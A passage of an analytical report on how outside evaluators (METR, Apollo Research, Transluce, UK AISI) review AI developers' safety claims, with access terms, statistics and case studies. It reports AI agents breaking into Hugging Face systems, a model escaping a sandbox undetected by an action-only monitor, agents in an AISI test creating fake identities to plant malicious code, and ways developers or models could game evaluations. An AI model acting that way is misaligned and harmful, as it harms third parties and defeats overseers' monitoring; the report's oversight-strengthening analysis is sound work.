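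The March report had five redactions. METR thought they were all reasonable but had minor objections to some of the labels. Anthropic labeled four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property, but METR noted that one of these passages was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. METR also thought Anthropic could publish part of one passage with little downside.

This is better than an unexplained gap in the text, because someone who has read the missing passage tells readers whether it matters. But it only covers passages that were originally in the report. Anthropic also privately gave METR information that never appeared in any version, and METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included it.

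METR told readers when private information had changed its mind. It marked some objections in the March review as resolved by private correspondence, and explained why it had downgraded others. In one exchange, Anthropic revealed that a test of whether Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model had probably done worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. Readers can tell which of METR's opinions depend on private evidence, though they still can't check that evidence.

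### A report that companies could not veto

METR's 2026 agreements with Anthropic gave the company a general right to veto publication. In its reviews, Anthropic only had METR reword one minor point in March, and it requested no redactions in May. Also in May, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) on terms that gave the companies involved less control. The report assesses whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR ran its own tests and wrote a private report for each company. The companies then chose which of their non-public information METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report.

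METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small unauthorised operations, but not ones that would be hard to stop. The companies probably did not welcome this conclusion, so its publication is some evidence that METR had editorial freedom.

METR acknowledges limits to that freedom. Any company could leave silently before it approved the release of its information, so outsiders don't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It says its need for good relations with the companies influenced such decisions. A reader commented below METR's post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does.

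The terms of METR's work differed as follows:

| Work | What METR received | Company's control over publication | Edits METR disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, 2025 | Draft paper, description of data, transcripts | Written approval | Removed a comparison with the draft |
| Anthropic, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal documents, checklist answers, one interview | Review, informally understood to cover only confidential information | None |
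| Anthropic, March and May 2026 | Unredacted passages, internal documents, written answers | General veto | Reworded one minor point in March |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models and non-public information | Approval of its own non-public information, and a right to leave silently | Removed some supporting details and made minor corrections |

If a developer hires only one reviewer, its power to veto publication doesn't make a published favourable verdict less informative, because the reviewer still had to reach that verdict. But if the developer hires three reviewers, who judge the claim independently, and publishes only one favourable verdict, it is hiding the other two reviews just as it might hide runs. Suppose each reviewer rejects 80% of wrong claims and 5% of right ones. An outsider who started at even odds should then put the chance that the claim is wrong at 33%,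 compared with 17% if there had been only one reviewer.

The harm therefore comes mostly from reviews that outsiders never hear about, and from reviewers who soften their criticism to avoid a veto. Anthropic reduced the danger of hidden reviews in 2026 by letting METR say publicly, at any time, that it was reviewing the reports. If METR had announced a review and then published nothing, people would have asked why. Every developer could grant this permission without revealing anything confidential. METR wants to go further and let companies control only what is redacted.

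### How much assurance these reviews give

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification. These levels provide a rough standard for comparing the arrangements. The top two were not yet feasible in January 2026, so none of METR's work should be rated above the second level.

The gpt-oss review probably does not meet even the lowest level. For that review, METR read documents about an experiment but did not test the fine-tuned models. Its reviews of Anthropic's reports gave more assurance, because METR could compare internal documents with written answers and, once, with an employee's account. METR still took Anthropic's word for important facts. The Frontier Risk Report comes closest to an audit, since METR tested the internal models itself, but METR writes that it did not design the pilot to provide "robust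 accountability".

A methodology review of an internal replication can therefore give outsiders fairly good assurance about the plan and the analysis. Competent reviewers can spot a weak baseline, a badly worded survey or a test that a model would recognise. They can give much less assurance about which model the developer tested and whether it left out any runs, because reviewers learn this mainly from the developer.

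### Asking for what the developer did not offer

The main objection to methodology reviews is that reviewers see mostly what the developer selects. Defenders of these reviews can reply that reviewers are free to ask for more and can tell the public if the developer refuses.

METR's experience gives this reply some support, because its reviews put information on the public record that developers had not offered at the start. Its requests for more information exposed both the mistaken checklist answer and the miscounted survey. When OpenAI refused to share its thresholds, METR was able to publish that refusal, even though OpenAI had to approve the text.

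But all these requests concerned subjects METR already knew about. Like the academics who worked with Meta, reviewers can't ask for what they don't know exists. The checklist helps because it includes a catch-all question about essential information, but a dishonest company could answer that falsely too. METR found Anthropic's errors because Anthropic cooperated, and might have found nothing by asking the same questions at a company that wanted to hide its errors.

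Reviewers can do better if they choose the evidence themselves. Suppose a developer fine-tunes its closed model ten times, finds emergent misalignment in four of the runs, and gives reviewers complete records of the other six. The reviewers could study those records for months and never see the effect. If they instead had a list of all ten runs and picked three at random, the chance of missing all four bad ones would be

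6/10 × 5/9 × 4/8 ≈ 17%.

With five runs picked at random, it would be about 2%. A small random sample is therefore more useful here than a large one the developer chooses. But the list of runs must be complete, and reviewers can't check that without something like hashed run logs.

The threat to disclose a refusal is also weaker if the developer must approve the disclosure. The contract should let reviewers publish, without approval, a list of everything they requested and whether they received it. An entry saying that the developer refused to provide a complete list of training runs since 1 October would reveal no trade secret. METR came close to this in 2025, when it listed the five subjects on which it had asked Anthropic for more detail and described how the company had responded.

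Confidentiality also limits who can check the reviewers. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. This protects the company's secrets, but colleagues who might have noticed a missing question can't see the evidence. METR's review of the first Anthropic report began this way, though Anthropic later let METR share information with the rest of its core staff.

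Finally, reviewers can make requests only if someone has invited them. Anthropic published its next major risk report in August 2026. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors, had the authority to request an external review of the report. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), noted that the Trust had not done so.

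## Evaluators inside the company: OpenAI in 2026

In July and August 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating a security breach. AI agents that the company was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two of the researchers worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. METR's earlier reviewers had mostly read what a developer sent them, but these investigators could work through OpenAI's records on its premises and ask staff for more. In September OpenAI promised outsiders far wider access, and in November it signed agreements with four organisations. The agreements fall well short of the promise, but they let outsiders check some things that they couldn't check by reviewing documents.

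### Six days on site

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the terms of their investigation along with their findings. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in or the quality of the company's own investigation. They took no payment.

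OpenAI's staff answered questions and collected data on request. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter summary under the same title, counts about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their raw reasoning. Almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as relevant. The data OpenAI first supplied had some limitations, so the investigators asked for a fuller set of transcripts, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the research institute GovAI.

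The investigators could not query the main model involved, which only OpenAI's staff could use; GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. They could read what the main model had done, but could not give it new tasks to find out why it had acted that way or how often it would do so again. There was also so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Under the same terms, an evaluator checking an internal replication could read the closed model's answers but could not ask it new questions.

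OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. Where it did, the investigators tried to agree with the company on wording that would tell readers something was missing. They also stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text noted it. This statement is useful because the investigators could have made it less reassuring to warn readers of a gap without revealing the missing information. It covers only redactions, but OpenAI also commented on the draft more generally, and the investigators changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response.

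Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, use the case to show how little authority outside auditors have. They note that the only external investigation of the break-in consisted of three people working for six days on seven questions, without the main model and subject to OpenAI's redactions. The investigators were open about their limits but called the exercise an excellent precedent. They thought it very valuable that OpenAI brought in outsiders early, while its own inquiry was still under way and its staff were unusually busy.

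That defence is reasonable for an emergency, when the alternative was probably no outside investigation. Developers plan an internal replication in advance, so they would have less excuse for terms this narrow.

OpenAI also wrote its own report on the incident, drawing partly on the investigators' work. The investigators did not see this report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their assignment. A reader who knew that METR and Redwood Research had worked on the case could easily assume that the two organizations had endorsed both reports.

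### From pledge to contract

A few months earlier, in March 2026, Anthropic had let a METR staff member spend three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor its AI agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer's internal systems. The staff member found several previously unknown weaknesses, including one that METR thought would be very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is probably the best evidence so far that working inside a company helps evaluators find problems.

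In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Charnock and colleagues take employee-like access to mean access to the same systems, staff and documents available to employees who do similar risk assessments, or to senior alignment researchers.

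*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported later that month that OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before the assessors publish them. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it could do harm in an internal replication, because the developer might retrain the model in the meantime and announce that the finding no longer occurs. The assessor should publish the original result and identify the checkpoint that produced it, even if a later checkpoint does better.

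On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the four assessors. Their assignments differ a good deal:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which tests models for secret disloyalty to their developers | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months; two public reports |
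| Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models | Models' internal activity, to monitor and debug training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers; it will also publish findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, probably, its monitoring systems | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no payment; no published results about models used only inside OpenAI |

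The clearest evidence that these contracts do not fulfil Altman's pledge comes from Transluce, one of the assessors, which writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI chooses which internal tests Transluce may review and decides whether to grant requests for more.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported further criticism. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' assignments were very narrow, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff message each other. She argued that talking to employees helps outsiders discover what they are missing.

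OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the assessors are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI could be giving outsiders more access than almost any other developer does and still less than it promised.

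Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme, partly because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling what it agreed to under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but sees the company's silence about Altman's much stronger commitment as a sign of retreat. Anthropic has pledged an ongoing arrangement, which would go further than OpenAI's fixed-term pilots if Anthropic carries it out.

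Transluce will get access to at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but its contract lets it publish results only about released models. That restriction would seriously weaken a report on an internal replication. Under it, an evaluator could not have told the public anything about OpenAI's "helpful-only" GPT-4o, or about the main model in the Hugging Face break-in. However, Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the company's management will see them.

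On the other hand, Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI granted or refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

### Apollo Research's pilot

Of the four agreements, Apollo Research's is the most useful to examine closely because the company has to defend specific claims. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". They want to know whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. They will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened while OpenAI's staff used the models, and whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind it.

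The pilot covers training because the finished model may show no sign of a problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of how its staff intervened in training, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. It will also provide computing power for Apollo's own tests, and researchers who can explain the background.

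Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the remaining questions, each with its methods, conclusions and limits. It can also tell the public about the conditions of its work, a right it calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect what readers can judge.

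The rules about employees are stricter. Apollo can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance, though it can ask for more people to be added. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

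If an engineer told the team, "We tried that experiment in the spring and saw the effect," Apollo could look for the run in the training records and publish it if it was there. If the records were gone and OpenAI would not confirm the engineer's account, readers would learn only that the company had declined to confirm something. They would still learn more than from a document review, in which the reviewers might never have met the engineer.

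The pre-approved list matters more than the confirmation rule because it affects which stories the evaluators hear. Suppose five people in a department of 100 know about an unreported run. An evaluator who interviews ten people at random has about a 42% chance of meeting at least one of the five, and one who interviews 30 has about an 84% chance. If the company chooses the interviewees, the chance could be zero, whether or not anyone intended that. An employee with a worrying story may also stay quiet after learning that the evaluators have to involve management. Anthropic's 2025 arrangement was better in this respect because it let METR contact staff privately.

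### Testing a developer's claim

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer state a safety claim and that the evaluator try to verify or refute it, then publish the verdict. This design suits internal replications well because a developer that reports a null result is already making a claim.

Suppose that outsiders find emergent misalignment in an open-weight model, and a developer announces, "This finding does not occur in our model." As it stands, the claim is too vague to refute. It names no checkpoint, dataset or size of effect, so the developer could dismiss any contrary result as a different phenomenon. The evaluator's first task is to get the developer to commit to something more exact, such as:

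*Training the launch checkpoint of Model X on these 6,000 examples of insecure code, at any of five listed learning rates and for up to 1,000 steps, raises its rate of misaligned answers by less than three percentage points.*

The evaluator can then attempt the refutation in two ways. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) distinguishes tests that the developer runs on the evaluator's behalf from tests that evaluators run themselves. In a developer-run test, the evaluator sends a fixed set of questions and receives the model's answers. This exposes fewer of the company's secrets, and Apollo thinks developers should start running such tests right away. But outsiders have to trust that the answers came from the right checkpoint, and the evaluator can't follow up on a strange answer. An evaluator with direct access can change the test as results come in, so Apollo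 considers direct access strictly more useful.

In the example, the evaluator starts by repeating the developer's experiment, which used 300 training steps and raised misalignment by one point. The evaluator runs the same procedure on the open-weight model as a positive control. It then looks for conditions that the claim covers but the developer didn't try, such as 900 steps or a higher learning rate, and writes new questions that nobody at the company has seen. It also searches the training records for earlier attempts and asks the staff who ran them what they saw.

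Apollo's post describes a further check, called a process review, in which the developer hands over a record of what went wrong during training and how it responded. Even if each response is reasonable, staff who repeatedly notice bad behaviour and add training data to remove it may end up with a model that merely looks good on the tests they watch. This could easily happen with a published finding such as emergent misalignment. Once the test questions were public, a developer could train its model to answer them well, and the launch checkpoint would pass.

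The evaluator might then reach any of several verdicts:

| What the evaluator finds | What it should publish |
|---|---|
| Rises clearly below three points in every condition tested; the positive control works; no unreported runs in the records | The claim held in the conditions tested |
| A rise of nine points after 900 steps | The claim is false |
| No clear rise, but the developer refused to allow more than 300 steps | The claim held up to 300 steps, and the developer prevented a test of the rest |
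| No clear rise on the published questions, but a rise of eight points on new ones | The claim is false, and the model may have learned the published questions |
| No clear rise at launch, but a large one in an earlier checkpoint, which staff then trained away | The claim held for the launch checkpoint, but readers need to know its history |

It is easier to refute a claim like this than to verify it, and claims that something never happens are the hardest to verify. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), one of the four claims that developers must be able to make is that models never attempted subversion while the company was using them internally. Suppose an evaluator reads 3,000 transcripts at random and finds no attempt. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of this outcome is

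(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰,

which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001. The evaluator can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. If the company's agents had carried out ten million tasks, that would still leave room for up to 10,000 attempts. An honest verdict would give the limit, and would not repeat the word "never".

Who chooses the claims also matters, because a developer will probably pick claims it expects to hold up. Apollo reduced this problem at OpenAI by publishing its four claims six weeks before the pilot, which covers the same four. For internal replications, the outside researchers could supply the claim.

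Apollo has an interest in promoting this design, since it had already said that it wanted to do such work.

### Two standards for judging the pilot

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that developers and evaluators should settle before an embedded assessment begins. Their recommendations are considerably more demanding than Apollo's agreement:

| Design question | GovAI's recommendation | Apollo's pilot |
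|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | At least model alignment, the monitoring of internal AI agents, and the agents' permissions and security controls | Alignment, and whether anyone would detect subversive reasoning |
| How do they gather information? | The same access as comparable employees, with reasons for any refusal | Selected models, data and records; pre-approved staff; no Slack |
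| How long does the assessment last? | Indefinitely | Four months |
| When does it take place? | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents | One agreed period |
| What terms govern it? | Advance agreement on access, security, independence and legal protection | Access rules agreed in advance; OpenAI's protocols also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods |
| What does the public learn? | Detailed reports at least every quarter, with narrow redactions | Two reports, with redactions that Apollo can comment on |
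| Who hears about serious problems? | A senior employee responsible for safety, then the board or another oversight body | OpenAI's protocols cover oversight and dispute resolution |

Some of these gaps matter less for an internal replication than for the general oversight Charnock and colleagues have in mind. Four months is plenty of time to repeat a fine-tuning experiment. The restrictions on information matter more, because people who remember unreported runs may not be on the approved list.

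Inspectors in other industries also work under restrictions. International nuclear inspectors can visit only agreed points within a site, and the country can send its own people to accompany them. Each inspector also needs the country's consent, much as OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. European Central Bank inspectors get read-only access to a bank's systems. But a bank can't simply decline an inspection, whereas OpenAI invited its assessors and could decide not to invite them again.

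The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has more than 100 signatories and asks for five things. One is independence, which rules out assessors that a developer owns, that do significant other business with it, or whose payment depends on their findings. Transluce, which takes no payment, seems to meet this condition easily. Goodfire is a more doubtful case. Mowshowitz cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down, but thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work.

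The Forum also wants developers to use several organisations and let them disagree publicly. OpenAI has chosen four, which is a good start. But each has a different assignment, so readers will rarely see two of them judge the same evidence. For an important internal replication, it would be better to have two evaluators test the same claim separately.

The letter would allow only time-limited redactions that protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. OpenAI's contracts let it redact more, since its contract with Transluce allows redaction of non-public information in general. However, the letter also calls for direct communication with the board, and Transluce can take its concerns directly to the Safety and Security Committee.

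The next condition is that evaluators who reach unflattering conclusions are protected from retaliation, such as lawsuits or the loss of funding. Transluce's summary of its terms mentions no such protection. OpenAI pays Transluce no fee, so it can't retaliate by cutting one. But Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment with deeper access, and the details aren't settled, so Transluce, like METR, has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

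The pilots most clearly fail the last condition, which is access equal to that of highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. Both standards come from people who favour strong outside oversight, and two of the GovAI paper's co-authors also signed the letter. Transluce's chief executive signed it too, in a personal capacity, two months before the laboratory announced terms that do not meet the letter's standard. This suggests that the assessors accepted the best terms they could get, which makes their published lists of refused requests more valuable.

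Developers have reasons to limit access. Apollo's post on training runs separates secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from ones a person could pass on in a few sentences, such as an algorithm. A company can guard the first kind by limiting how much data leaves its computers, but that doesn't stop an evaluator from remembering an algorithm. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could agree not to join a competitor for some time afterwards, as some US bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised.

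Legal risk is harder to remove. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach, and a court could demand an evaluator's notes too. As long as embedding is voluntary, companies that allow it take on a risk that others avoid. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the findings come out. In an internal replication, such a clause would again let the developer choose whether to publish, unless the evaluator could announce the withdrawal. OpenAI would find it hard to withdraw quietly from Apollo's pilot, because Apollo has already told the public to expect two reports.

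### What access does not provide

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a point in its title that is easy to forget when arguing about Slack and approved staff. Access only gives evaluators a chance to collect evidence. An evaluator could spend four months inside the company, read everything and still not be able to tell outsiders whether a particular null result is correct. To show that, somebody has to run a test that could have contradicted the result and publish enough for readers to see what the test ruled out.

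More access may not help with some auditing tasks. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks as auditors and varied their size, how deeply they could see into the audited model, and how many questions they could ask. When the auditors estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people, extra questions and larger auditors improved the results more than deeper access did. When they tried to spot unfamiliar kinds of lie, deeper access sometimes made no difference or made their results worse.

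Another of their tasks, closer to the problem of internal replications, required the auditor to decide whether a developer had reported a model's real answer to a question or substituted the model's answer to a different question. Access to the model's internal activity was decisive in this task. The audited models were 1,500 small classifiers that the researchers had trained, so the result may not carry over to a large language model. But it suggests that evaluators should ask for deep access when they suspect substitution, and for more runs and computing power when they mainly need a precise estimate.

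A narrow assignment can also produce accurate evidence about the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessments could protect AI companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but apparently covered too little to change what employers did. An embedded evaluator who confirms that one finding does not occur in one checkpoint should therefore expect the company to cite the result as if it applied more broadly.

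Evaluators inside a company also depend on its equipment. OpenAI will supply the devices and infrastructure that Transluce's staff use on site. This protects the company's secrets, but it means the evaluators see the model through systems that OpenAI controls. If a screen shows the right hash for a checkpoint, they have to trust that the machine calculated it from the model they are about to test. Faking this for several evaluators over four months would take a lot of work, and some of the company's employees would know. The risk is probably small at OpenAI, but an evaluator can't rule it out just by working on site.

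## Government institutes as testers and witnesses

OpenAI chose its embedded evaluators and can decline to invite them back. Some governments have institutes that also test closed models, and a government can, at least in principle, pass a law requiring developers to cooperate. An institute could make an internal replication more credible in two roles. As a tester, it would itself run the outside researchers' experiment on the closed model. As a witness, it would watch the developer's staff run an experiment whose details everyone had agreed on beforehand.

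| Point of trust | Institute as tester | Institute as witness |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Writes its own | Agrees on it with the developer and the outside researchers |
| Model tested | Uses whatever model the developer supplies | Watches staff load the checkpoint |
| Running the experiment | Does it, given enough access and time | Watches, and can question staff |
| Analysis | Grades the answers | Takes a copy of the answers and grades them again |
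| Publication | Publishes what its agreement allows | Can announce the study in advance and report a missing result |

A tester depends less on the developer's staff, but the developer has to hand over much more. Institutes have so far worked as testers.

### What the UK institute receives

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is part of the government's science ministry. It has no legal power to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), so it relies on voluntary arrangements. AISI lists collaborations with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft on its blog.

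In October 2024, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described the access testers need to run good tests. They need a helpful-only version of the model as well as the one due for release, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and a way to fine-tune the model. They also need to talk regularly with the developer's staff, including about the developer's own test results. AISI has at least some of this access. Anthropic and OpenAI have given it details of their safeguards and what AISI calls non-public tooling, and it can switch off the filters that normally stop their models from helping hackers.

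Before AISI receives a model, its staff write and approve the test methods and a draft report, including the kind of headline claims they expect to make. AISI says this amounts to preregistration. Staff can't settle the final prompts and settings until they have the model, so they use separate tasks for tuning and testing. AISI doesn't mention publishing its plans, so outsiders can't compare them with the finished reports.

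AISI also doesn't say in its account who approves its publications, but it does publish findings that developers would probably rather not see published. In September 2026, for example, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI withholds some of its methods and asks companies to guarantee that they won't record its test questions. This makes its tests harder for outsiders to check, but also harder for developers to train for.

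### How access and time vary

Whether an institute could repeat an outside experiment depends on how deeply it can get into the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a different paper from the one on embedded assessments, surveyed public accounts of outside evaluations and proposed three levels of access. Applied to the emergent misalignment experiment, they would allow the following:

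| Level | What evaluators can do | What they could do with emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question the model, its earlier checkpoints and helpful-only versions, and read its written reasoning | Question a model that the developer had fine-tuned |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune on their own data, change how the model picks words, and see the probability of each word | Repeat the whole experiment |
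| AL3 | Also examine the model's internal activity and change the goal of its training | Look for internal features like the ones OpenAI reported |

Each level also brings more information about the model, from a list of safeguards at AL1 to full internal test reports at AL3. Charnock and colleagues think developers clearly could provide AL2 now, and note that OpenAI has offered fine-tuning before. They found no case of outside evaluators trying AL3 on a closed model.

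The time allowed for testing also varied. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. AISI and Apollo Research got less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI estimates that its quickest set of automated tests takes one to two weeks, including checking and writing up the results, and that its most thorough tests take several weeks. Charnock and colleagues observe that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods or rerun tests that failed.

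Limited testing time matters less for a replication, because the outside researchers have already designed the method. If the closed model is already on sale, there is also no launch date to meet, so the developer would have little excuse for allowing only a week. But it might refuse to let the institute fine-tune the model, which the institute would have to do to repeat the experiment.

### A test of an unreleased model

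On 2 December 2026, AISI published tests of how well a monitoring program can track what advanced models do. One of the models was a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. The testers told it to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The monitor had access to the model's actions but not its written reasoning.

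In the weakest sandbox, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 actually made got out without setting off an alarm. The figure for earlier models was below 15%. The 45% leaves out runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in this sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about

0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 16%

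of all runs. The higher figure is the one to use for a model that has decided to escape, and the lower one for how often this version escaped when someone told it to.

The public can conclude that this version of Mythos 5.2 often got past a weak sandbox and a monitor that had access only to its actions, and that earlier models did so less often. The test doesn't show that the model would try to escape without being told to, or that the released version would behave the same way with its safeguards on.

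AISI also tested a newer model, code-named DERWENT, which escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts. AISI did not say who had developed it. Readers can take the result as a sign of where the technology is going, but they can't test the product later or ask its developer to respond. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* puts the system tested first in its list of what an outside assessment should disclose. A null result on an unnamed model would be almost useless for checking a developer's replication, since nobody would know whose claim it supported.

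A day earlier, AISI had published a result that is easier to interpret. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes attacks on a simulated company network that had no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra did so on all 11 that it completed, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under these conditions is probably at least 78%, because a lower rate would produce 12 successes in 12 attempts less than 5% of the time.

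However, the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. The older model's failures suggest that the network was not simply easy. An institute that tests every major developer's models can make such comparisons regularly, using private tests that a single company could not run on its competitors' unreleased models.

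An institute's result also depends on which checkpoint it tests. In *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's simulated attacks in three of ten attempts, and a later checkpoint completed it in six of ten. The later checkpoint was probably more capable, because it also solved a second simulation that no earlier model had solved. The gap on the first simulation could easily be luck, since two equally capable checkpoints with a success rate near 45% would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

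### AISI's own mistakes

Government testers can also get an experiment wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking test in July 2026 in which AI agents left the simulated network and targeted real people. AISI ran the test 122 times on seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside their task, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

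AISI accepted part of the blame. Its staff had deliberately given the agents open internet access, and had not reconsidered this quickly enough as models improved. In some runs they had worded the task wrongly, so the agent believed it could not succeed within the rules. They also had no monitoring designed for the test. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. It said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review.

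The wrongly worded task is the most relevant error for replications. A similar mistake could produce a false finding about a closed model or hide a real one, and readers would tend to trust the result because it came from a government. The developer's staff might recognise the error, so the institute should let them read the transcripts before it publishes.

Something close to this happened afterwards. On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. AISI (2026) says that Anthropic did its analysis independently. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine runs in which Mythos 5 went beyond its task. This is consistent with AISI's total of ten, since the tenth run involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

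AISI also reran its own experiment in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often decided, for reasons that did not hold up, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results, which makes it less likely that the behaviour was just a product of AISI's mistakes.

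Readers can compare the two accounts, which helps because Anthropic might prefer to blame the test and AISI the model. But this was the reverse of an internal replication, because the outsiders already had results from the closed model and the developer examined their records. Outsiders normally have no such records of a developer's own experiment.

### Access that depends on Washington

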